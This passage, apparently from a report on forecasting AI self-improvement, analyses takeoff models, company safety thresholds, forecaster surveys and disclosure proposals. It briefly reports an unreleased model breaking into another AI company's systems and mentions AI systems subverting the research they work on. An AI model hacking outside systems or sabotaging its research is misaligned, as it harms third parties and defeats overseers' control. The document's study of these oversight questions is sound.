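| Month | First process | Second process | Total | Overall speed-up that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 hours | 50 hours | 100 hours | |
| 1 | 50 hours | 25 hours | 75 hours | 33% |
| 2 | 50 hours | 12.5 hours | 62.5 hours | 20% |
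| 3 | 50 hours | 6.3 hours | 56.3 hours | 11% |

Measurements of the second process alone would not show a slowdown, and an observer who saw only the first month's total might expect a takeoff.

A gain can also have a low limit. A kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel for Gemini was a gain of this kind, while training methods have improved by many factors of ten and may still improve much more. AI is likely to help first with problems whose answers take little time and compute to check, such as kernels, and later with problems like new network designs, which take much more. Early successes may therefore come mostly from the parts of training with the least room to improve.

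Data could run short as well. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. It seems that companies can benefit only once from filtering out bad web text. Practice environments for reinforcement learning are more promising, because companies can keep making new ones and AI can help.

If human judgement became the bottleneck, the response of research effort to better models would shrink too.

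FOOM is still possible despite these limits, and a new discovery could start another period of rapid improvement after the first one ends. But because of the limits, forecasters need to know which parts of AI development are improving and how much further each can improve.

### Acceleration in a few skills

AI progress might also accelerate only in the skills that AI research rewards. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities, in contrast to the broad capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy. Improving an algorithm usually gives a clear score, unlike managing a hospital or negotiating a contract, so AI can practise it repeatedly. AI could keep getting better at improving algorithms while those algorithms did less and less for its other abilities.

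The condition for acceleration could then be met with little effect on the economy. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect it would also show up in other work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics. A burst of mathematical discoveries is therefore poor evidence of a broad takeoff, because a narrow one would also produce it.

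A narrow acceleration could still become a broad one, for example if AI discovered a way for models to learn from very few examples or to keep learning while people use them. Forecasters could watch for this by tracking two groups of tests, one with answers that a program can check and one that needs expert judgement. If progress speeds up only on the first group, the acceleration is probably still narrow.

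### A threshold that may be invisible at first

Burtsev (2026) argues in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* that AI development could cross the threshold from slowing progress to self-sustaining acceleration before capability visibly speeds up.

Burtsev's model resembles the model of an epidemic. An epidemic grows when each infected person infects more than one other, and AI progress amplifies itself when each gain in research ability leads to a larger one. He defines a reproduction number:

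R = χa / σ

Here *a* is how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research, χ (chi) is the share of that potential increase that reaches the next system after testing, training and deployment, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. Gains grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1.

Yudkowsky compared the start of a takeoff to a nuclear pile, but each generation of neutrons lasts far less than a second, while a new AI system takes months to develop. In Burtsev's model, an extra gain in research ability can grow at most R-fold in each development cycle. If a cycle takes six months and R is 1.1, the gain needs at least 3.6 years to double. Growth this slow would at first be almost impossible to distinguish from ordinary progress. If R is 2, the gain can double every six months.

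Progress can also be rapid when R is below 1. More chips and researchers speed it up, but in the basic model they do not change R. A steep capability curve is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification.

Burtsev illustrated this with several scenarios. He set the starting point so that AGI would take 24 years without any feedback from AI to AI research:

| Feedback | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
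|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 72 |
| R always below 1 | 21 | 53 |
| R slightly above 1 for a while | 13 | 12 |
| R far above 1 for a while | 4.5 | 0.45 |

In the third scenario, R falls back below 1 well before AGI, but the brief period above 1 permanently moves progress ahead. Nobody has measured *a*, χ or σ, and Burtsev chose values that would produce different outcomes, so the numbers are not forecasts. His argument about visibility is more robust because it depends only on a delay between one AI system and the next.

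In the model, a takeoff could also begin without any one company crossing the threshold. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.8 from their own work, and each gains another 0.3 from the other's published ideas and tools. Together they have an R of 1.1, which measurements inside one company could miss. This kind of takeoff is closer to Hanson's picture, in which many firms improve one another's tools, than to Yudkowsky's picture of a single project.

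### Measuring the response to better models

If the threshold does not correspond to any particular level of capability, a milestone such as a certain score or time horizon can't show that AI has crossed it. Forecasters need to know how much each improvement in AI speeds up the research that produces the next one.

Suppose a company releases three models in turn and measures how much more algorithmic progress its researchers make with each one than with the one before, using the same staff and chips. The figures here are invented:

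| New model | Gain on the capability index | Gain in research output | Gain in output per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 points | 30% | 7% |
| Second | 4 points | 60% | 12% |
| Third | 4 points | 100% | 19% |

The index rises by the same amount with each model, so a chart of capability would be a straight line. But the response nearly triples and passes the 15% threshold with the third model.

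Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial of how extra AI capability affects productivity. Whenever a company has a new model, it could give some research teams access a month or two before the others. This would be easier than taking AI away from a team, because everyone would still have a good model. The trial would have to measure improvements to algorithms rather than lines of code or hours saved.

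The company would also need to check whether the threshold had changed. If its algorithms were improving less for the same research effort, a 19% response might no longer be enough. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing and how they divide R&D spending among people, experiments and AI agents. Tadepalli's results also suggest that the growth rate of efficiency is the most valuable number.

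A company could test whether a shortage of chips would stop the acceleration by giving teams different, randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents for the extra labour, which would be cheaper than hiring people. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If the answers were 10%, 15% and 90%, extra researchers would be of little use without extra chips, and progress might soon stall even with full automation.

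One reading above the threshold could be a temporary spurt or a measurement error. It would be direct evidence that AI progress had begun to sustain its own acceleration if the response stayed above the threshold for several models and the gains extended to skills that are hard to check. Readings that stayed far below the threshold would count against an imminent takeoff, even if models kept breaking records.

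## Named milestones set by forecasters and AI companies

Forecasters and AI companies have named stages they expect AI to pass through, such as "superhuman coder" and "automated research intern", but they seldom measure how much research speeds up when models improve. The named stages now appear in forecasts, safety rules and company targets. Some have exact definitions, while others depend almost entirely on the judgement of the company that chose them.

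### The AI 2027 ladder

The most detailed set of milestones comes from AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI goes from automating code to superintelligence in nine months. In its takeoff forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland define four stages. For each stage, they guess the progress multiplier that AI at that stage would bring, and how long people would need to reach the next stage without AI help and with the same chips.

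| Stage | What the AI can do | Progress multiplier | Years people alone would need to reach the next stage (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of the company's best coder, 30 times faster | 5 | 4 (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of no gap at all |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best human researcher, 30 times faster | 25 | 19 (2.3 to 380) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 250 | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) |
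| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | 2,000 | None |

The definitions also require the company to be able to run 30 times as many superhuman coders as it has human researchers, using 5% of its computing power. A company with 1,000 researchers would need to be able to run 30,000 agents, which together would do as much coding as 900,000 copies of its best coder. Unlike a superhuman coder, a superhuman AI researcher must also be good at choosing experiments.

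"Vastly better" means that a superintelligent AI researcher's lead over the best researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one, measured in doublings of the value of their work. If the best researcher's work is worth eight times as much as the median researcher's (three doublings), the AI's work must be worth 64 times as much as the best researcher's (six doublings). Superintelligence requires a similar lead in every field, measured against the best and median professionals in the whole field rather than in one company.

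### Turning the gaps into a takeoff speed

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate takeoff speed by dividing the time people would need by the progress multiplier. Research that would take people four years takes about ten months at a multiplier of 5 and about two months at a multiplier of 25. Because the multiplier rises from 5 to 25 as AI improves, the research takes somewhere between two and ten months. If the multiplier rises by a steady percentage with each step of progress, the research takes about five months.

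The same arithmetic gives about three and a half months for the next gap and two for the last, which brings the total to a little over ten months. Kokotajlo and Lifland ran a simulation that also varied the uncertain inputs, and the median result was about a year. By their central guesses, AI would do more than a century of human research in roughly a year.

They explain the gap between the coder and the researcher in the most detail. They gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for machines. They gave a 55% chance that the AI would lack some research skills only because nobody had trained it in them. People would then have to build new practice environments, which might take one to four years, or up to 15 if training in them needed much more computing power. They gave the remaining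 30% to a scientific obstacle, such as the AI needing too many examples to learn, which they thought people would take two to 15 years to overcome.

The later gaps are much more speculative. The interval for the last gap is 2.4 to one million years of human research, which would take anywhere from under four days to 4,000 years at a constant multiplier of 250. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuition. Estimates differ even for the first gap, where four forecasters from FutureSearch gave a median of about six and a half months, compared with less than four months in the simulation.

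### How much the choice of gaps matters

The distances between the stages are partly arbitrary, since nothing about AI research makes twice the gap between the median and best researchers a natural place for a milestone. In the example above, a superintelligent AI researcher would have to be 8 times as good as the best person if the definition used the gap itself, and 512 times as good if it used three times the gap.

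The choice of definitions makes less difference in a fast takeoff than in a slow one. Suppose halving the gap between the two stages halves the human research needed, from 19 years to nine and a half. If the multiplier climbs from 25 towards 250 as assumed, the time falls only from about three and a half months to just under three, because most of it is spent on the early part of the gap. If the multiplier stays at 25, the time falls from nine months to four and a half. Forecasters comparing the two kinds of takeoff should therefore settle the definitions before either stage arrives.

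A bigger weakness is that nobody can observe how long people would have taken to make the same progress without AI. Suppose AI goes from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher in five months. AI made research 24 times as fast if people would have needed ten years, but only 3.6 times as fast if they would have needed a year and a half. A short interval is still evidence of a fast takeoff, since the world gets a much better AI within months, but it doesn't show how much of the speed came from AI.

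### What the AI Futures Model changed

On 31 December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland announced a replacement, the AI Futures Model. Its first stage is the automated coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. The model redefines a superhuman AI researcher as one that could make all of the company's human researchers obsolete. It also adds a stage before superintelligence, for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

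More importantly, the model now uses the same equations to get from each stage to the next, and it tracks two skills, coding and research taste. Once AI has automated coding, further improvements in coding matter less because the company still has a limited supply of chips for experiments. The speed of takeoff then depends mainly on research taste, which determines how much a company learns from each experiment. If taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last. Otherwise, progress slows until the company gets more chips. The same balance between better researchers and scarcer ideas determines whether Eth and Davidson's *r* is above 1.

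In the new model, the supply of chips can grow during takeoff, unlike in the 2025 forecast. AI also speeds up research less before it can do all the coding, which is the main reason the new model puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model did. Its takeoffs range from a few months to a long stall. Lifland, whose earlier median was about a year, now gives a 30% chance that superintelligence will follow the automated coder within a year. Kokotajlo trusts the model less for takeoff speed than for dates because few people have studied the period after full automation.

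In the new model, research taste is a more important early sign than coding. The *TasteVal* experiments are a first step towards measuring it, but they used tidy problems and tested each AI model only after it was finished. Repeating them on successive AI models would show whether improvement in taste was speeding up.

### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

AI companies, unlike forecasters, name stages to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for AI self-improvement.

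A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. OpenAI must then apply stricter security controls to the model.

OpenAI defines its Critical threshold as fully automated AI R&D, which a model can reach in either of two ways. The first, which OpenAI treats as the leading indicator, is to be a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The second is to produce a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out adequate safeguards.

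OpenAI describes a Critical model as capable of "recursively self improving", but the definition doesn't require self-sustaining acceleration. A company that produced a new generation every four weeks for years would meet the speed test even if its pace never increased. Progress at that rate would still be extraordinary, and much stronger evidence about takeoff speed than reaching High, because people who expect a gradual takeoff also expect AI to become a good research engineer.

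OpenAI may soon change this wording. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Then one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and early tests suggested that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would revise the framework for more capable models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the revision as a rewrite already in progress. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still used the High threshold to assess self-improvement.

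### Which models have reached High

According to OpenAI, none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached the High level for self-improvement in July 2026. GPT-6 Astra did better on the company's debugging test in September, but OpenAI said its score was still too low to indicate that level.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached OpenAI's High tier for AI self-improvement in November, while GPT-6.2 Sol did not. In a passage that thezvi quotes, OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra its first "externally released" model to meet the threshold. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, therefore did not meet it. OpenAI's wording leaves open whether an unreleased model met the threshold earlier, which matters because a company can use such a model for its own research months before the public hears of it.

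OpenAI defines High by how much a model helps researchers, but uses benchmarks to judge whether a model has reached it. A model might fix nearly every bug in the test yet save researchers little time, because they spend most of it waiting for experiments. Researchers could also get a great deal of help from a model that scores poorly on OpenAI's chosen tasks. By mid-August, agents were already running for three workdays for every day of human labour, which sounds like more than one assistant per researcher, yet none of OpenAI's released models was at High. A trial comparing research teams with and without a model would directly test whether it meets the definition.

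### Objections to the Critical threshold

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the speed test would trigger too late, after about three years' worth of progress. At five times the normal pace, that much progress would take about seven months. If "several months" meant three, the test would trigger after 15 months' worth of progress. OpenAI hasn't said how many months it means, so the test could trigger anywhere in this range or later.

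According to the same critique, OpenAI has not defined a generation or explained how to compare progress between releases. This is a serious problem for forecasters because OpenAI could call GPT-6.2 either a new generation or an update to GPT-6, and that choice could decide whether the company had met the speed test. A milestone defined as a fixed gain on a broad index, measured by an outside group, would be less open to dispute.

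The test also counts calendar time when research is paused. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and on 18 August its largest planned run was still on hold. Suppose AI could produce a new generation in four weeks, but a two-week safety pause increased the total to six. Compared with a 2024 pace of 20 weeks, the company would be 3.3 times as fast instead of five, and would miss the threshold even though its AI was just as capable. Any measure of speed should therefore record pauses separately.

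The objection about lateness applies less to the other route to Critical, because a superhuman research scientist could appear before anyone had seen months of faster progress, and OpenAI would then have to halt. But the framework has no test for "superhuman" comparable to Kokotajlo and Lifland's requirements for speed and number of copies, so OpenAI would have to decide for itself when a model qualifies.

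The critique recommends halting when an independent body finds that METR's time horizon has passed two months. Independent evaluation would help, but two months of full-time work is about 350 hours, far beyond the range where METR's estimates are reliable. To measure a horizon that long, METR would need many longer tasks that models could not cheat on. Even then, the time horizon would measure skill, not whether research had sped up.

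The critique also found that self-improvement was the only tracked risk for which OpenAI reported no outside evaluation of GPT-5.5. For the next release, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reported that METR had judged the model would not enable fully automated AI R&D. But METR relied partly on test scores and incident reports that OpenAI supplied, so it could question the company's conclusion without fully replacing its evidence.

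### Thresholds at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

As of 2025, Anthropic's safety policy also set separate thresholds for skill and speed. A model would cross the first if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It would cross the second, higher threshold if it could dramatically accelerate progress, which Anthropic defined as achieving two years of progress, at the average rate from 2018 to 2024, in one year.

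*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* contrasts Anthropic's threshold, a twofold acceleration in progress, with OpenAI's fivefold one. Anthropic's threshold gives an earlier warning, but reaching it is weaker evidence of a fast takeoff, because progress could also double in a gradual one. The two thresholds are not directly comparable, because OpenAI compares new progress with progress in 2024, while Anthropic used a six-year average and counted growth in effective compute. A company could therefore reach Anthropic's threshold by buying far more chips, so Anthropic would still have to show that its AI had caused the acceleration.

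Google DeepMind's 2025 framework set one threshold for AI that had already been used in AI development and had made progress substantially faster than in the past. It set another for AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team devoted to improving AI, at roughly the same total cost. Replacing a whole team is a stricter requirement than Anthropic's, which is to replace an entry-level researcher, because a team also chooses and interprets its experiments. The first threshold doesn't put a number on "substantially", so people could disagree about whether a doubled pace at Google, like the one METR reported at Anthropic, would meet it.

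### OpenAI's automated research intern

Companies can have a reason to delay saying that a model has crossed a safety threshold. OpenAI, for example, would have to halt development if a model reached its Critical threshold. With public targets, companies have an incentive to announce early that they have met them.

According to eWeek, in October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set targets of building an AI assistant as capable as a research intern by September 2026 and a stronger AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI declared on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the first target.

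OpenAI uses "research intern" to mean an AI that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. For example, a researcher might ask it to test whether three ways of filtering training data improve a small model, and to report the results. The researcher would still decide whether data filtering was worth studying and what to do with the results.

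The definition seems to have been more ambitious earlier in the year. In March, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the target as an "autonomous" intern that could handle tasks lasting a few days. A system that works autonomously for three days is a much stronger sign of automation than one that a person directs throughout. The task length stayed the same, however, so OpenAI set at least that part of the standard before seeing the results.

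OpenAI's evidence came from its own records of how researchers use agents. It reported that agents' success rates were rising and that researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. It noted that it also had much more computing power by then, which could explain part of the increase.

These records show that agents had become useful, but the records are a poor match for the definition. People had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and the definition includes tasks of several days. An intern can work under human direction, so some intervention is acceptable, but OpenAI hasn't said how much would be too much or what success rate it requires. A system that finishes half of its three-day tasks and one that finishes 95% of them could both count as interns, although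 a researcher could safely leave only the second unsupervised.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI chose the target, defined it, collected the evidence and announced its own success. No outside group confirmed the result. The claim may well be true, since a few days is a modest length for predefined tasks, but it is hard to use in a forecast without knowing what would have counted as failure.

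An outside evaluator could check this without much difficulty by picking 100 recent research tasks at random, each of which took a skilled researcher two to five days. Agents would get the same instructions and data as the researchers, with at most an hour of human help per task. Experts would then grade both sets of reports without knowing which were the agents'. The evaluator could compare success rates from year to year and lengthen the tasks as agents improved.

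### OpenAI's automated AI researcher

OpenAI's target for March 2028 is less clearly defined. The company wants an AI researcher that can work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), "enabling iterative improvements". It has not said how good the research must be, how much supervision is acceptable or how much faster progress should become.

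These gaps leave room for very different systems. A modest version might be one agent that does the work of an ordinary researcher and reports to a manager each week, which might speed up research only a little. An ambitious version would be what OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls "a whole research lab in a data center", according to Heaven. It would have many agents that could work coherently for as long as people wanted, and it would be close to OpenAI's Critical threshold.

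If OpenAI's AI researcher were as good as the best human scientists and much faster, it would meet the company's own definition of Critical, and OpenAI would have to stop further development until it had suitable safeguards. Forecasters could watch for OpenAI announcing an AI researcher but rating the same system below Critical, which would suggest that the researcher was less than superhuman or that OpenAI was using different standards for its target and its safety rules.

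OpenAI might miss the date because it chose to go slower, so a miss would not prove that AI lacked the ability. The company says it should not necessarily pursue rapid recursive self-improvement, and that it doesn't yet know how to get all the way there safely. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules the same weekend the company announced its research intern.

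### The milestones compared

The table sorts the milestones by what their definitions test. "Skill" means what AI can do, "share" means how much of the work it can take over, "speed" means how fast AI progresses, and "deployment" means whether a company has used the AI. The Anthropic and Google DeepMind rows use the 2025 wording.

| Milestone | What it tests | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
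| Superhuman coder | Skill and running cost | Only with access to the company's coders, tasks and computing budget |
| Automated coder | Share of coding | Partly; staffing gives clues, but a company may keep coders it could replace |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Skill, and share of all research in the newer definition | Only with access to the company's research |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Skill | Not yet; nobody has a scale that reaches far enough above the best people |
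| Artificial superintelligence | Skill at all cognitive tasks | One clear failure could rule it out, but no set of tests could fully confirm it |
| OpenAI High | Uplift in the definition, skill in the tests | Partly; outsiders could run similar tests but lack the 2024 baseline |
| OpenAI Critical, research scientist | Skill | Partly, with access to the model and an agreed test |
| OpenAI Critical, one-fifth of the time | Speed | Partly; release dates are public, but a "generation" has no fixed size |
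| Anthropic, entry-level researcher | Skill and share | Only with access to real research tasks |
| Anthropic, two years' progress in one | Speed | Only with reliable figures for effective compute |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Deployment and speed | Partly, but "substantially" needs a number |
| Google DeepMind, replacing a team | Skill, share and cost | Only with access to a team's work and budget |
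| OpenAI research intern | Skill | Yes, if OpenAI supplied past tasks and agreed on a success rate |
| OpenAI AI researcher | Skill | Not until OpenAI gives a fuller definition |

None of these definitions tests whether one improvement in AI makes the next come faster. The AI 2027 ladder comes closest because its multiplier rises from 5 to 25 and then to 250, but those numbers are Kokotajlo and Lifland's guesses. To test them, a company would have to measure the multiplier at each stage. If it measured 5 at the superhuman coder stage and only 6 at the superhuman AI researcher stage, a large gain in AI skill would have sped up research very little.

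Most of the rows also depend on companies sharing private records. OpenAI says the law should require it and its competitors to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Such a rule would be far more useful if it fixed the definitions and tests in advance, so that companies could not change them as a target date or safety threshold approached.

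## Forecasts on record and how to write a question that can be resolved

Few published forecasts directly address whether AI progress will speed up. One exception is a small pilot survey that METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight participants had experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and the other ten were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events in general.

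METR asked for the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow at least as much as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That would require at least three times the 2018–2024 average pace. On the rough figures used earlier for the Epoch index, effective compute grows 13.5-fold in a normal year, or about 3.75 doublings. Over six years, that comes to about 22.5 doublings, so the question would resolve yes only if effective compute doubled that many times in two years. At the doubled pace that METR later reported at Anthropic, it would double about 15 times in two years.

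The experts' median answer was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. METR then asked how these forecasts would change if AI passed certain tests. Given AI that outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. The experts' median rose only to 20.5%, so as a group they treated the milestone as almost no evidence about speed. Both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks, because many of them expected that by 2027 anyway.

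A yes resolution would not prove that AI had caused the acceleration, because effective compute also grows when companies buy more chips. The answer would also depend on judgement, because no single benchmark suits both a weak model and a far stronger one. Under the rules, a hypothetical panel of experts would compare the models by their economic value, and someone would have to appoint that panel before the question could resolve.

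The two groups disagreed much more about consequences than about speed. METR asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for each event, and the experts' was above 18%. The gap remained when forecasters assumed a threefold acceleration. All these medians are fragile because there were 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

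### Forecasts of dates and forecasts of speed

According to Futunn, on 4 May 2026 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028 at 60%. If that means an AI able to build its own successor, the forecast is only about when that happens. It would come true whether the successor took two weeks or two years to build, and whether it was far better or only slightly better than the AI that built it.

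Clark's forecast is also hard to score without a definition, because AI companies use the term in different senses (Los Angeles Times, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, 2026). If the term covers any help from AI, the forecast was already true when Clark made it.

*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late 2025 survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel about AI-driven AI research. The median expert thought the best model would score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

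A miss that large may be evidence of acceleration, or the forecasters may have misjudged how close models already were. The score was also coarse. A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved 5 of 15 problems, so each problem was worth nearly seven percentage points.

The AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and how quickly superintelligence will follow.

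Forecast dates can change a lot. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes that an early report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, also based on effective compute, had a median of 2050. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (November 2026), Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation of Anthropic's progress leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Whether it compounds is the main dispute, so this is better read as a conditional claim about speed than as a new date.

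| Forecast | Answer | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute grows three times as fast for two years before 2029 (METR) | 20% from experts, 8% from superforecasters | Speed, with a deadline |
| Recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028 (Clark) | 60% | Date |
| At least three companies with five or fewer full-time staff are each worth $10 billion (Forecasting Research Institute) | Even odds by the end of 2032, from the median expert | Date |
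| Claude leads Anthropic's research (Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi) | Mid-2027, if the trend continues | Date |
| Superintelligence within a year of the automated coder (Lifland) | 30% | Speed |
| Speed-up in 2026 (Ryan Greenblatt, cited by thezvi) | 1.15 to 1.3 times | Speed |

Greenblatt's forecast is the easiest to compare with evidence. METR's estimate of about 2 counts against it, although the top of Greenblatt's range matches the bottom of the range METR considers plausible.

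### Why the answers stay in dispute

Much of the evidence may never become public. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), including 11 who worked or had worked at leading AI companies. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep more and more of the most capable research models for their own use, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

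The most common reason for not releasing such a model was that it would help competitors. Ten researchers also mentioned the shortage of chips. One suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries, in which case a company would lose money by renting the chips to customers. Ten thought financial pressure would encourage companies to release the models, since they have to show investors growing revenue.

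These interviews provide no probabilities or dates, and the interviewees are not a representative sample of the field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, chose many because they had written about self-improving AI, and found others through recommendations. But the interviewees' main prediction has partly come true. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that unreleased models accounted for much of the acceleration METR found at Anthropic. Outside accounts of such work are scarce, and *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) presents a report published in October 2026 as a rare look inside.

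Companies' public statements can be misleading. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August 2026 that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, which METR read, the company's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called exceeding 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

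METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. A question about whether Anthropic had doubled its pace by August would have resolved no based on the public report, though the private report left the answer open.

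METR's findings are hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints an explanation from Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what was driving the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. This is a good reason to hide methods, but a weaker one to hide detailed estimates of speed, which the redactions also limited, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

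Even with full access, a question that specifies only that AI progress must have doubled could resolve either way, depending on the measure. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In the same investigation, other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express.

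Definitions also change while a question is open. In 2025 Anthropic's policy compared new progress with the average from 2018 to 2024. According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. A question about "Anthropic's acceleration threshold" that was open during this revision would have changed meaning. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed the new threshold, while Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" it.

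Finally, companies could game a published target without lying. A company that wanted credit for an AI-written algorithm could ask its agents to rediscover a trick its engineers already knew, or compare the result with outdated code. To avoid attention, a company could instead have an engineer make the last edit, so that no algorithm was entirely AI's work.

### Proposals for disclosure

Outsiders can do some of the measuring. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several straight and accelerating curves to public data on four measures of capability, and tested how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. Capabilities can accelerate for many reasons, though, and outsiders can't tell from public data whether people or AI did the research, because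 those records are inside the companies.

OpenAI supports its call for mandatory public tracking by arguing that reports on risks, incidents and safeguards are "necessary, but not sufficient" (quoted in Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*). In September 2026, Clark, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among those who signed, as individuals, a paper urgently asking for more transparency about how far companies have automated their research, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom (2026).

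A duty to publish would help only if it covered the right numbers. In their October 2026 paper for the research organisation RAND, Sarma and colleagues found that one of these, the computing power companies give to experiments directed by AI, was missing. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the share of technical advances that AI produces. Companies could publish both without describing their methods, so McCandlish's objection applies less strongly to these figures.

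For figures that are still too sensitive to publish, Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting to governments, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. The reports would include incidents in which AI systems subvert the research they are working on. But a takeoff inside one company would be hard to detect from industry totals. If one of five equally large companies began making progress five times as fast and the others did not speed up, the average would be only 1.8 times the old pace. Governments would need each company's figures, even if they published only the average.

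*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) proposes that companies quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks from automated research. Officials need expertise to interpret such reports, so *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recommends building it. Their organisation, the Institute for Progress, proposes at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress could subpoena Anthropic, a quicker route that thezvi supports.

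Giving independent evaluators inside access is the most practical of these ideas for forecasters, because it has already produced a usable answer. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence but allowed METR to publish its main conclusions, and a forecasting question can be written to resolve on conclusions like these.

### A question drafted in full

Take the weak milestone "an AI system writes an algorithm that a company deploys", which Google had met by May 2024. A stricter version might read:

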